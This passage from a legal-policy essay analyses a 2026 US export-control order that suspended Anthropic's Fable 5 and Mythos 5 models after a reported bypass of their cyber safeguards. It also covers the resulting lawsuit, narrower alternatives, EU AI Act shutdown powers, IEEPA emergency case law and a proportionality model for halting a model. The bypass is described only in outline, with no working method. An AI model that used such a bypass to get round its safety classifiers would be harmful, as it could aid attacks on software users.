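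The geographical scope is harder to justify. The military-intelligence rule concerns listed countries, but the order applied to every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on that basis. Officials might reply that a hostile service can use an account opened anywhere, but it could also use one opened by an American, which the order did not restrict.

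Sanctions law may not have been a better fit. IEEPA covers more kinds of transactions than the export rules do, and the Treasury has already used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But it also has an exception for "informational materials", which helped TikTok's users in 2020.

### The dispute about the danger

The administration blamed Anthropic for the order. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the bypass could turn Fable into a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it refused. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company's conduct had destroyed trust.

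Anthropic answered that the technique was narrow and amounted to asking the model to find and fix flaws in a piece of software. On 12 June it said the government had given it only verbal evidence. When it later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the one example of attack code in Amazon's report.

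Kessler said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". According to Anthropic, researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does such evaluations, tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extremely strong. Both accounts can be true, because a strong safeguard can still fail in a way that worries officials. But the government has not published an assessment explaining why this failure justified the order.

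The choice of target also drew criticism. Rozenshtein cited reports that officials had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon, which encouraged suspicions of a grudge. Not all of the legal scholars and policy analysts who objected thought the danger was imaginary. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, focused on the secrecy and lack of warning, since no developer could have planned for such a rule.

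### How far a court could have gone

Congress has made export-control decisions unusually hard to challenge. Section 4821 of the 2018 act exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on arbitrary agency decisions. Judge Nichols applied that statute to the TikTok ban in 2020, but Anthropic could not have counted on using it against the June 2026 order.

A company can still claim that officials acted ultra vires, but the standard is very demanding. The D.C. Circuit applied it in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), after Commerce had put a Chinese textile maker on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the act did not allow blacklisting for human rights abuses. The judges refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that Commerce had clearly violated a specific command in the statute, so a court applying the same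 standard could find Commerce's interpretation of "export" strained and still let the order stand.

The firm and its users could still bring constitutional claims. The firm could argue under the Fifth Amendment that it should have had notice and a chance to reply, though *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit ruling that best supports this, came only in August. Users could argue, as WeChat users did in 2020, that the order restricted their speech. That claim would give a judge a reason, which the export statute does not supply, to examine milder measures.

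### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the June order, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did so on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Legion, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and relied on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion argued in its complaint that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a small firm could not win back ground it lost during a suspension, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

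Legion alleged that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction.

The exemption in the 2018 act would have been an immediate obstacle to the claim under the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion's evidence of harm was more promising because it could point to particular employees who had lost a tool they needed, whereas the French campaigners against the TikTok block had failed to show how the block affected them. But a judge would also have had to weigh the government's warning about cyberattacks before either side had tested it.

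The court never decided these questions. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed its complaint. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims (*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). HSF Kramer concludes that a firm may recover faster by negotiating than by suing. That was probably true for Anthropic, but Commerce kept a power whose limits no judge had defined.

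### Would a narrower order have worked?

A less-drastic-means test starts with the order's aim. Suppose the aim was to keep foreign intelligence services and criminals from using Fable 5 for attacks they could not otherwise carry out. If Anthropic's tests were right, the reported technique did not enable such attacks, and they could have got the same help from a Chinese model. The order would then have had little connection with its aim, much as shutting Bank Mellat out of London did little while similar banks could still operate there. The government's best answer is that nobody knew on 12 June how far the technique could go, and that leaving the model online to find out was a risk.

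The inclusion of Mythos 5 is more puzzling. The reported bypass defeated Fable's safeguards, but Mythos had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected partners. Concern about foreigners among those partners might have justified a separate restriction, but Amazon had found a different problem.

Several narrower options existed, or came into use before the order ended:

| Option | Evidence that it was possible | Risk it would have left |
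|---|---|---|
| Block the reported technique | Anthropic later trained a classifier that stops it in over 99% of cases | Related techniques, and use of the flaw while the classifier was being built |
| Temporarily block more security-related requests | Fable's classifiers already refused many harmless requests as a safety margin | Requests that the classifiers failed to recognise |
| Limit Fable to approved organisations | Commerce allowed this for Mythos on 26 June | Misuse by someone inside an approved organisation |
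| Exempt Anthropic's foreign staff | Commerce did so on 26 June | A leak or misuse by an employee |
| Cover only the countries of concern | The military-intelligence rule already lists them | Users who hide their location or use accounts elsewhere |
| Set a deadline for nationality checks | Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to allow for collecting nationality data | Foreign use until the deadline |

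The White House also used the third option without a formal order. In June it asked OpenAI to release its new model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said such arrangements should not become normal practice. For the public, a limited release is almost as restrictive as a shutdown, but it keeps the model available to people who use it to repair software.

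The exemption for Anthropic's staff is the clearest case of a milder measure available from the start. Rozenshtein warned that a ban covering foreign employees could exclude the researchers needed to fix the flaw. Commerce already knew who employed them, and the company could check their identities. Officials could have written the exemption into the first letter unless they suspected the staff themselves.

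Whether the order was necessary for ordinary users depends on the wording of the test. None of the alternatives would have removed as much risk on the first evening as switching Fable off, so the order might have passed Germany's "equally effective" test. Under Canada's "real and substantial" wording, Anthropic could have argued for a temporary block on a wider range of security work. It had already built classifiers with an adjustable margin, and it could send blocked requests to an older model. A court would have needed technical evidence on how quickly Anthropic could have widened the margin.

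Sacks's account matters because asking Anthropic to repair the flaw was a milder measure than an export control. If Anthropic had clear evidence of the flaw and refused to act, the government could fairly say it had tried the milder measure first. But if officials gave the company about a day and described the problem only verbally, the refusal is weaker evidence of whether a repair was possible. The request to withdraw the model voluntarily was hardly milder, since users would have lost access either way.

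The order restricted only foreigners, so the government could also argue that Anthropic chose the worldwide shutdown. That is technically true, but Commerce had demanded immediate compliance, and the company could not distinguish foreigners from other users. A fair balance would therefore have to include the harm to American customers and to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models when it lost access.

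The case for a full halt weakened each day. Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocks some harmless coding requests but leaves the rest of the model usable. Under the French ruling on TikTok in New Caledonia, officials could have stopped the service only until such a substitute was ready. The June order had no such condition, although negotiations produced a similar result within 18 days. The success of the negotiations does not prove that the first letter was unnecessary, since the shutdown gave Anthropic a strong reason to cooperate.

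### Powers written for AI models

Anthropic did not object to shutdown powers in general. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, Amodei had published an essay proposing such a power, with protection against political favouritism. An executive order of 2 June had created only a voluntary scheme, in which developers can show the government an advanced model up to 30 days before release.

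The European Union has a statutory power. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission tell the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Its power differs from the one Commerce used in several ways:

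| | US export-control letter | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emerging technology essential to national security, or an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use | The Commission considers the measure "necessary and appropriate" |
| Who decides | The Commerce Department | The European Commission |
| Necessity or proportionality | A general statement of policy, with no required finding about alternatives | Written into the power, and EU law separately requires proportionality |
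| Time limit | None; the letter lasts until Commerce changes it | None in the article |
| Hearing beforehand | Not required by the export rules | Normally at least ten working days to respond, unless urgency prevents it |
| Route to court | No ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act; ultra vires and constitutional claims remain | The EU's General Court, which can also suspend a measure |
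| Status | In force, and used in June 2026 | In force |

Article 93 also offers milder steps. The Commission can demand that a provider comply with its ordinary duties, or reduce a risk after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a Europe-wide danger. Its AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. With Fable 5, the Commission could have made a promise to build a new classifier legally binding without taking the model offline.

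However, the steps are optional, and the article requires serious and substantiated concern for risk-reduction measures but not for withdrawal. Read literally, the article sets a vaguer condition for the harshest measure. Judges could correct this through the EU's general principle of proportionality, which requires an authority to choose the least onerous of several suitable measures. A provider that ignores the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

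A provider would normally have two months to ask the General Court to annul such a measure. Bringing the case does not suspend the measure, so the provider would have to apply separately for an urgent suspension and show that it faced serious and irreparable harm. A company that lost most of its European customers in two weeks might still struggle to show this, because EU judges usually consider financial loss repairable with money later.

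In the United States, a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would create a dedicated shutdown power. A proposed amendment in Britain would provide for emergency shutdowns of data centres, which house the computers that AI models run on. A data centre may also serve hospitals, banks and shops, so closing one can do far more collateral damage than suspending a model. An order to the developer would usually be less drastic. Shutting down a data centre would be easiest to justify when such an order would fail because the developer refused to obey or could no longer control its model.

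Without a dedicated power, British ministers could try to close a data centre under the Civil Contingencies Act, subject to its proportionality condition and 30-day limit. American officials can keep using private letters. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary scheme.

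## Applying national-emergency tests to threats without borders or an end date

Commerce did not have to show an emergency when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, because the export statute, unlike IEEPA, does not require one. In early 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. In the lawsuits that followed, American judges had to consider how an emergency statute applies to dangers that come from abroad and have lasted for decades.

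### The tariff cases

A president may use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) only "to deal with" an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must come at least substantially from abroad. The act does not define either phrase. Trump used it to put tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods, saying those countries had failed to stop drug traffickers. He separately ordered tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, saying persistent trade deficits had hollowed out American manufacturing.

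When five small businesses and 12 states sued, the government replied that courts could never question the president's view that IEEPA's conditions were met. In *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025), three judges of the Court of International Trade rejected that argument. They noted that IEEPA does not say a president may act whenever he "finds" a threat, and concluded that Congress had left the law's conditions for courts to enforce. They did not examine the emergency declarations themselves, which the states had not challenged. In *Canadian Courts Are Holding the Line on National Emergency Powers*, Jain (2026) contrasts Canada's review of emergencies with the American political question doctrine, which often keeps judges out of national security decisions. The trade court refused to apply that doctrine, but it still reviewed less than the Canadian courts did in the convoy case.

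The judges struck down the drug-trafficking tariffs because they did not "deal with" trafficking. They read the phrase to require a direct link between a measure and a problem, as when a dam deals with flooding by holding back a river. Taxing lawful imports does not catch smugglers. The government said the tariffs pressured other countries to catch smugglers, but the judges answered that almost any burden on a foreign country could count as pressure. They ruled only that IEEPA did not allow the tactic, not that it would fail. This is stricter than the British approach in *Shvidler*, where an asset freeze could be justified by the signal it sent to other people.

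The trade court struck down the worldwide tariffs for a different reason. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 already lets a president respond to balance-of-payments deficits with tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days, and the court held that Trump had to stay within those limits. It therefore did not decide whether trade deficits were "unusual and extraordinary". A critic in Just Security pointed out that an appeals court had upheld President Richard Nixon's 1971 tariffs under identical wording in an older statute. The trade court thought Nixon's tariffs were different because he had limited them and because Congress passed section 122 afterwards.

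In the Federal Circuit's *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025), most of the judges found Trump's tariffs unlawful, but only because IEEPA did not authorise tariffs so broad. Judge Richard Taranto, dissenting with three colleagues, gave the fullest defence of the government's view of the threats. The challengers had argued that trade deficits were too old to be unusual. Taranto replied that a problem can build slowly and then become a crisis, as debts do before a bankruptcy, and that Trump had cited a rise of more than 40% in the annual goods deficit over five years.

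Taranto also thought a president could "deal with" a threat through pressure. In *Dames & Moore*, the Supreme Court had accepted the use of frozen Iranian assets as a bargaining chip, although the assets had not caused the hostage crisis. Taranto would strike down a measure only if it was so broad that it must have had another purpose. His reading fits the precedent better than the trade court's, but it leaves judges looking for a hidden motive, which is hard to prove.

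In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court settled the dispute over tariffs by six votes to three on 20 February 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, which belongs to Congress. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether either threat was unusual and extraordinary, or whether pressure can "deal with" a threat. Roberts also declined to define the other limits of the power over imports.

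Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, pointed out that under the ruling a president could still block every import from China but could not charge a one-dollar tariff on them. Under a less-drastic-means test, a tariff might be the milder alternative to an embargo. Roberts answered that the two differ in kind because a tariff raises revenue. The ruling leaves in place IEEPA's powers to freeze assets and prohibit transactions, which could still be used against a technology firm.

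Roberts and two colleagues also relied on the major questions doctrine and said it has no exception for emergencies. But Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, so a firm cannot count on it when challenging a national-security order.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the lower courts paused their rulings, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court's decision, almost nine months after the trade court found them unlawful. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* reports that Trump formally ended them the day of the decision and responded with a global surcharge under section 122. That statute caps the surcharge and limits how long it can last.

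### Proving that a danger is imminent

IEEPA does not require a danger to be imminent. Article 15 of the European Convention does, though the Strasbourg court accepts that an attack can be imminent even when nobody knows its date. The "only way" rule in international law also requires imminence. The International Court of Justice interpreted the rule in 1997, after Hungary stopped work on a Danube dam project with Slovakia because it feared damage to drinking water and wildlife. The court held that a distant peril can be imminent if it is sufficiently certain to happen. Hungary lost because the damage was still uncertain and there were other ways to prevent it.

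Officials may be unable to show that harm from a new technology is imminent or certain, but they might argue that their last chance to prevent it is. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights tomorrow, and officials expect criminals to need a year to build a weapon with it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, explain that preventing the use of weights becomes very difficult once they are public. If officials wait for clearer evidence, they could lose the ability to act.

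That argument still needs evidence that the harm is likely, since otherwise it would justify stopping almost any publication that cannot be undone. It is also much weaker when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because the developer can withdraw the model later. The government can then often watch how people use the model before deciding whether to intervene, unless serious harm could happen within hours of release.

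### Whether one country can reduce a global danger

In 2019 the government of the Netherlands argued before the Dutch Supreme Court that the country produced only a small share of the world's greenhouse gases. The judges upheld an order that the environmental group Urgenda had won, which required the government to cut Dutch emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. They reasoned that each country must do its part and that no reduction is negligible.

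This reasoning suits climate change because cutting one country's emissions reduces the global total. A dangerous AI model is different because an attacker needs only one. If an equally capable model is available abroad, stopping the local one may achieve almost nothing. A national halt mainly delays the threat until a rival catches up, so its value depends on how long that takes and what the government does in the meantime.

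A country can do more if it controls something the rest of the world needs. Barnett and colleagues note that a few dozen advanced factories produce the most powerful AI chips. A pause in chip production could therefore slow development everywhere, unlike an order that stops one company from releasing one model. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a state might even impose such a pause alone as a last resort.

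A government might also argue that its halt will persuade other countries to impose their own. That would probably not be enough under the trade court's reading of "deal with", but Taranto would accept it if persuasion was the real aim. IEEPA would still be an awkward basis for such an order, because it covers foreign threats and property in which foreigners have an interest, and the developer might be an American company selling to Americans. Officials would have to show that the danger came substantially from abroad, perhaps from hostile intelligence services.

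### Alternatives whose effects are unknown

When a danger is new, nobody may know how well an emergency order or a milder alternative would work. Germany's constitutional court accepts a tenable forecast in this situation, while South Africa's appeal court required proof, and the choice of standard can decide the case.

Holding both measures to the same standard of evidence would be fairer. Officials sometimes reject an alternative as unproven when their own order is also unproven. Officials who accept engineers' estimates as support for a shutdown should also accept them as support for a filter.

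It is easier to prove that a milder measure is available than that it would work. Barnett and colleagues describe "structured access", in which a developer gives a limited group of users controlled access to a model, and rate it as having no technological hurdles. This rating is useful evidence where the statutory test is whether milder measures are reasonably available, but it does not establish how much misuse structured access would prevent.

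Some alternatives to a total halt also produce the missing evidence about a model's safety. If a developer gives the model to 50 hospitals and software companies for two weeks, officials can see whether its safeguards hold. A total halt provides much less information about ordinary use. Publishing the weights would provide plenty, but only after the release could no longer be reversed. When two measures look equally uncertain, officials have good reason to choose one they can test and reverse.

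### Emergencies with no natural end

An emergency under IEEPA expires after a year unless the president renews it, which he can do as often as he likes. Taranto cited research showing that these emergencies last more than nine years on average and have grown longer in each decade. The first, declared over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979, is still in force. The legal scholar Elena Chachko counts 54 active national emergencies of all kinds, up from 30 in 2013, in *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, published in Notice & Comment.

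Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court invalidated such legislative vetoes in 1983, so Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency over the president's objection. Justice Kavanaugh argued that Congress can also refuse to fund the president's measures. Withholding funds is less effective against an order that costs the government almost nothing, such as a ban on releasing a product.

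Courts have occasionally asked whether an emergency is over. In *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* (1924), a property company challenged rent controls that Congress had imposed on Washington because of a wartime housing shortage. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a law depending on an emergency can lose its force when the facts change, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for evidence. But in a 1948 case about deporting a German after the Second World War, the justices left it to the political branches to decide when a war had ended.

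*Chastleton* helps a firm only if the danger fades. If a foreign rival releases the same abilities, a danger from AI may grow even as an emergency order against it becomes useless. Such an order needs an end point that does not depend on the danger disappearing, such as the date when a narrower safeguard will be ready or the legislature will have had time to pass an ordinary law.

### Who should control emergency power?

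Legal scholars have argued for decades about how much judges can do in these circumstances, mostly with terrorism in mind. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges should defer to the executive. They say that security and liberty often conflict, the executive has better information and can act faster, and judges have no reliable way to improve on its choices. They also doubt that governments panic in emergencies or that emergency powers always become permanent.

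David Cole argued in *Judging the Next Emergency* (2003) that even late rulings are useful because they limit what a government can do in the next crisis. The French judgment on TikTok may have that effect. The argument for deferring to the government because it has better information is also weaker when the order concerns a company's own technology. Intelligence agencies may know more about attackers, but the developer usually knows more about its model and how quickly it could add a filter.

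David Dyzenhaus argues in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that officials must always be able to justify their actions under the law, even in an emergency. He is particularly critical of "grey holes", in which courts review government action but place almost no real limit on it. He thinks these can be worse than having no review, because they make arbitrary power look lawful. A court would create a grey hole if it accepted a sentence copied from the statute as proof that officials had considered alternatives.

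Vermeule argued in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) that gaps in the legal limits on emergency powers are unavoidable because legislators cannot foresee every crisis and judges will not risk blocking a response to one. The American record partly supports him, since Congress exempted export controls from ordinary judicial review. But the Canadian convoy rulings show that judges can apply detailed emergency conditions, at least once the crisis is over.

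Oren Gross proposed a different solution in his 2003 article *Chaos and Rules*. He thinks officials facing a catastrophe may sometimes have to break the law, but that they must then admit it openly and let the public decide whether to forgive them. A legislature might later protect them from prosecution, or voters might remove them from office. Gross hopes this would stop judges from setting precedents by stretching ordinary law to excuse extreme measures.

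Critics, including Dyzenhaus, reply that the proposal frees officials from the law when people most need its protection. Officials also rarely admit to breaking the law when their lawyers can offer a plausible defence. The proposal works especially badly for orders to companies, because a firm may have to compensate its customers if it obeys an unlawful order and commits no offence if it refuses.

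Bruce Ackerman would rely on legislators more than judges. His 2004 article *The Emergency Constitution* proposes letting the executive act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for about two months. Each further extension would need a larger majority, rising to 60%, 70% and finally 80%, when just over a fifth of legislators could end the emergency by refusing to extend it. Under present American rules, a president can keep an emergency in force with the support of just over a third of one house.

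Cole objected that frightened legislators would vote for extensions, and that Ackerman's scheme would allow the detention of innocent people. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge doubted that anyone could separate emergencies clearly from normal times. Ackerman's requirement of rising majorities for extensions would still force a government to replace a long emergency with ordinary legislation. The requirement offers less protection to an unpopular or foreign-owned company, because 80% of legislators might vote to extend powers used against it.

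Alan Greene, who supported formal derogations during COVID-19, is more concerned with whether an emergency exists. In *Permanent States of Emergency and the Rule of Law* (2018), he criticises judges for deferring on that question and then relying on proportionality to limit the response. A proportionate response to a danger that never ends may also never end. He wants a narrower definition of emergency and closer review of whether the definition is met. The risk is that governments will respond by putting the same powers into permanent statutes.

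Chachko's proposal, called authority-matching, would help with part of this problem. Courts would presume that a president cannot use a broad emergency statute to avoid the limits of a specific statute that normally governs the subject. This presumption explains the trade court's reliance on section 122. It would do little for AI developers where Congress has passed no specific statute on dangerous models, because the president would have no narrower rule to avoid.

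### A 30-day halt on an AI model

Suppose a company is about to release a model, hosted on its own servers, that finds serious software flaws better than any model now available. The government orders the company to wait 30 days so that software makers can repair flaws the model has already found. Assume a statute authorises the order and the company challenges it under the four-part proportionality test.

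The aim is clearly important, since attacks on hospitals or power grids could kill people. The company should ask the court to define it as giving software makers 30 days to repair known flaws, rather than as eliminating the risk of AI cyberattacks. Any milder measure would fall short of the wider aim, as happened in *Hutterian Brethren*.

Whether a halt is rationally connected to its aim depends on when attackers could get similar abilities elsewhere. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. On either estimate, a 30-day halt would end before an open-weight rival caught up. But these are general estimates, and a foreign company's closed model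 could match this particular ability sooner. If one already does, as Anthropic found for the technique behind the June 2026 shutdown, the order has little connection with its aim.

A narrower measure than the halt would be to limit access to approved organisations for the same 30 days. Suppose that releasing the model to everyone would cause 100 points of expected harm, spread evenly over that period, and that the repairs then remove the danger. Suppose also that a 30-day halt would burden the company and its users by 20 points more than the access limit, and that a shorter halt would add proportionately less. These figures are illustrative.

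Let *D* be the length of the halt in days (up to 30), *T* the number of days until a rival matches the model, and *r* the share of the risk that the access limit removes. The halt's advantage over the access limit is then:

extra protection = (1 − *r*) × 100 × (the smaller of *D* and *T*) ÷ 30

extra burden = 20 × *D* ÷ 30

| When a rival matches the model | Access limit removes half the risk | Access limit removes nine-tenths of the risk |
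|---|---|---|
| After 30 days or more | A 30-day halt passes: 50 points of extra protection for 20 of extra burden | A 30-day halt fails: 10 points for 20 |
| After 10 days | A 30-day halt fails, but a 10-day halt passes: 17 points for 7 | Even a 10-day halt fails: 3 points for 7 |
| Already matched | Any halt fails for lack of a rational connection | Any halt fails for lack of a rational connection |

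Some of these results follow from the less-drastic-means test, before any balancing. If a rival will arrive in ten days, a ten-day halt protects people as well as a 30-day one, so the 30-day order fails even under Germany's "equally effective" formula. If no rival is close and the access limit removes nine-tenths of the risk, the halt fails this test under Canada's wording, but under Germany's it fails only at the final balance.

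With these figures, the balance shifts against a halt once the access limit removes 80% of the risk. Judges do not calculate proportionality this way, and Lord Leggatt's objection to a common scale would apply here too. A larger estimate of the possible harm would raise the 80% threshold. If an attack could kill thousands of people, a judge might reasonably accept a halt even if the access limit would remove 90% of the risk.

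The access limit might also protect people better than a halt. Approved software makers could use the model to find and repair flaws, which a complete halt might prevent. If their repairs prevented more harm than misuse of the limited release caused, the halt would be harsher and less effective, and would fail under either wording.

Renewing the order would become harder to justify even if the repairs took longer than expected. An open-weight rival would be due at the start of the fourth consecutive 30-day halt by Raschka's estimate, or the seventh or eighth by Epoch's. The danger might be greater by then, but this order would no longer reduce it much.

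Nobody may know whether the access limit removes 50% or 90% of the risk. The company would win if the government had to prove the figure was below 80%, but would probably lose if the government needed only a defensible estimate. To avoid deciding the whole month on a guess, a judge could uphold the halt for the first week, require tests of the access limit during that week, and make the government justify the remaining 23 days with the results.
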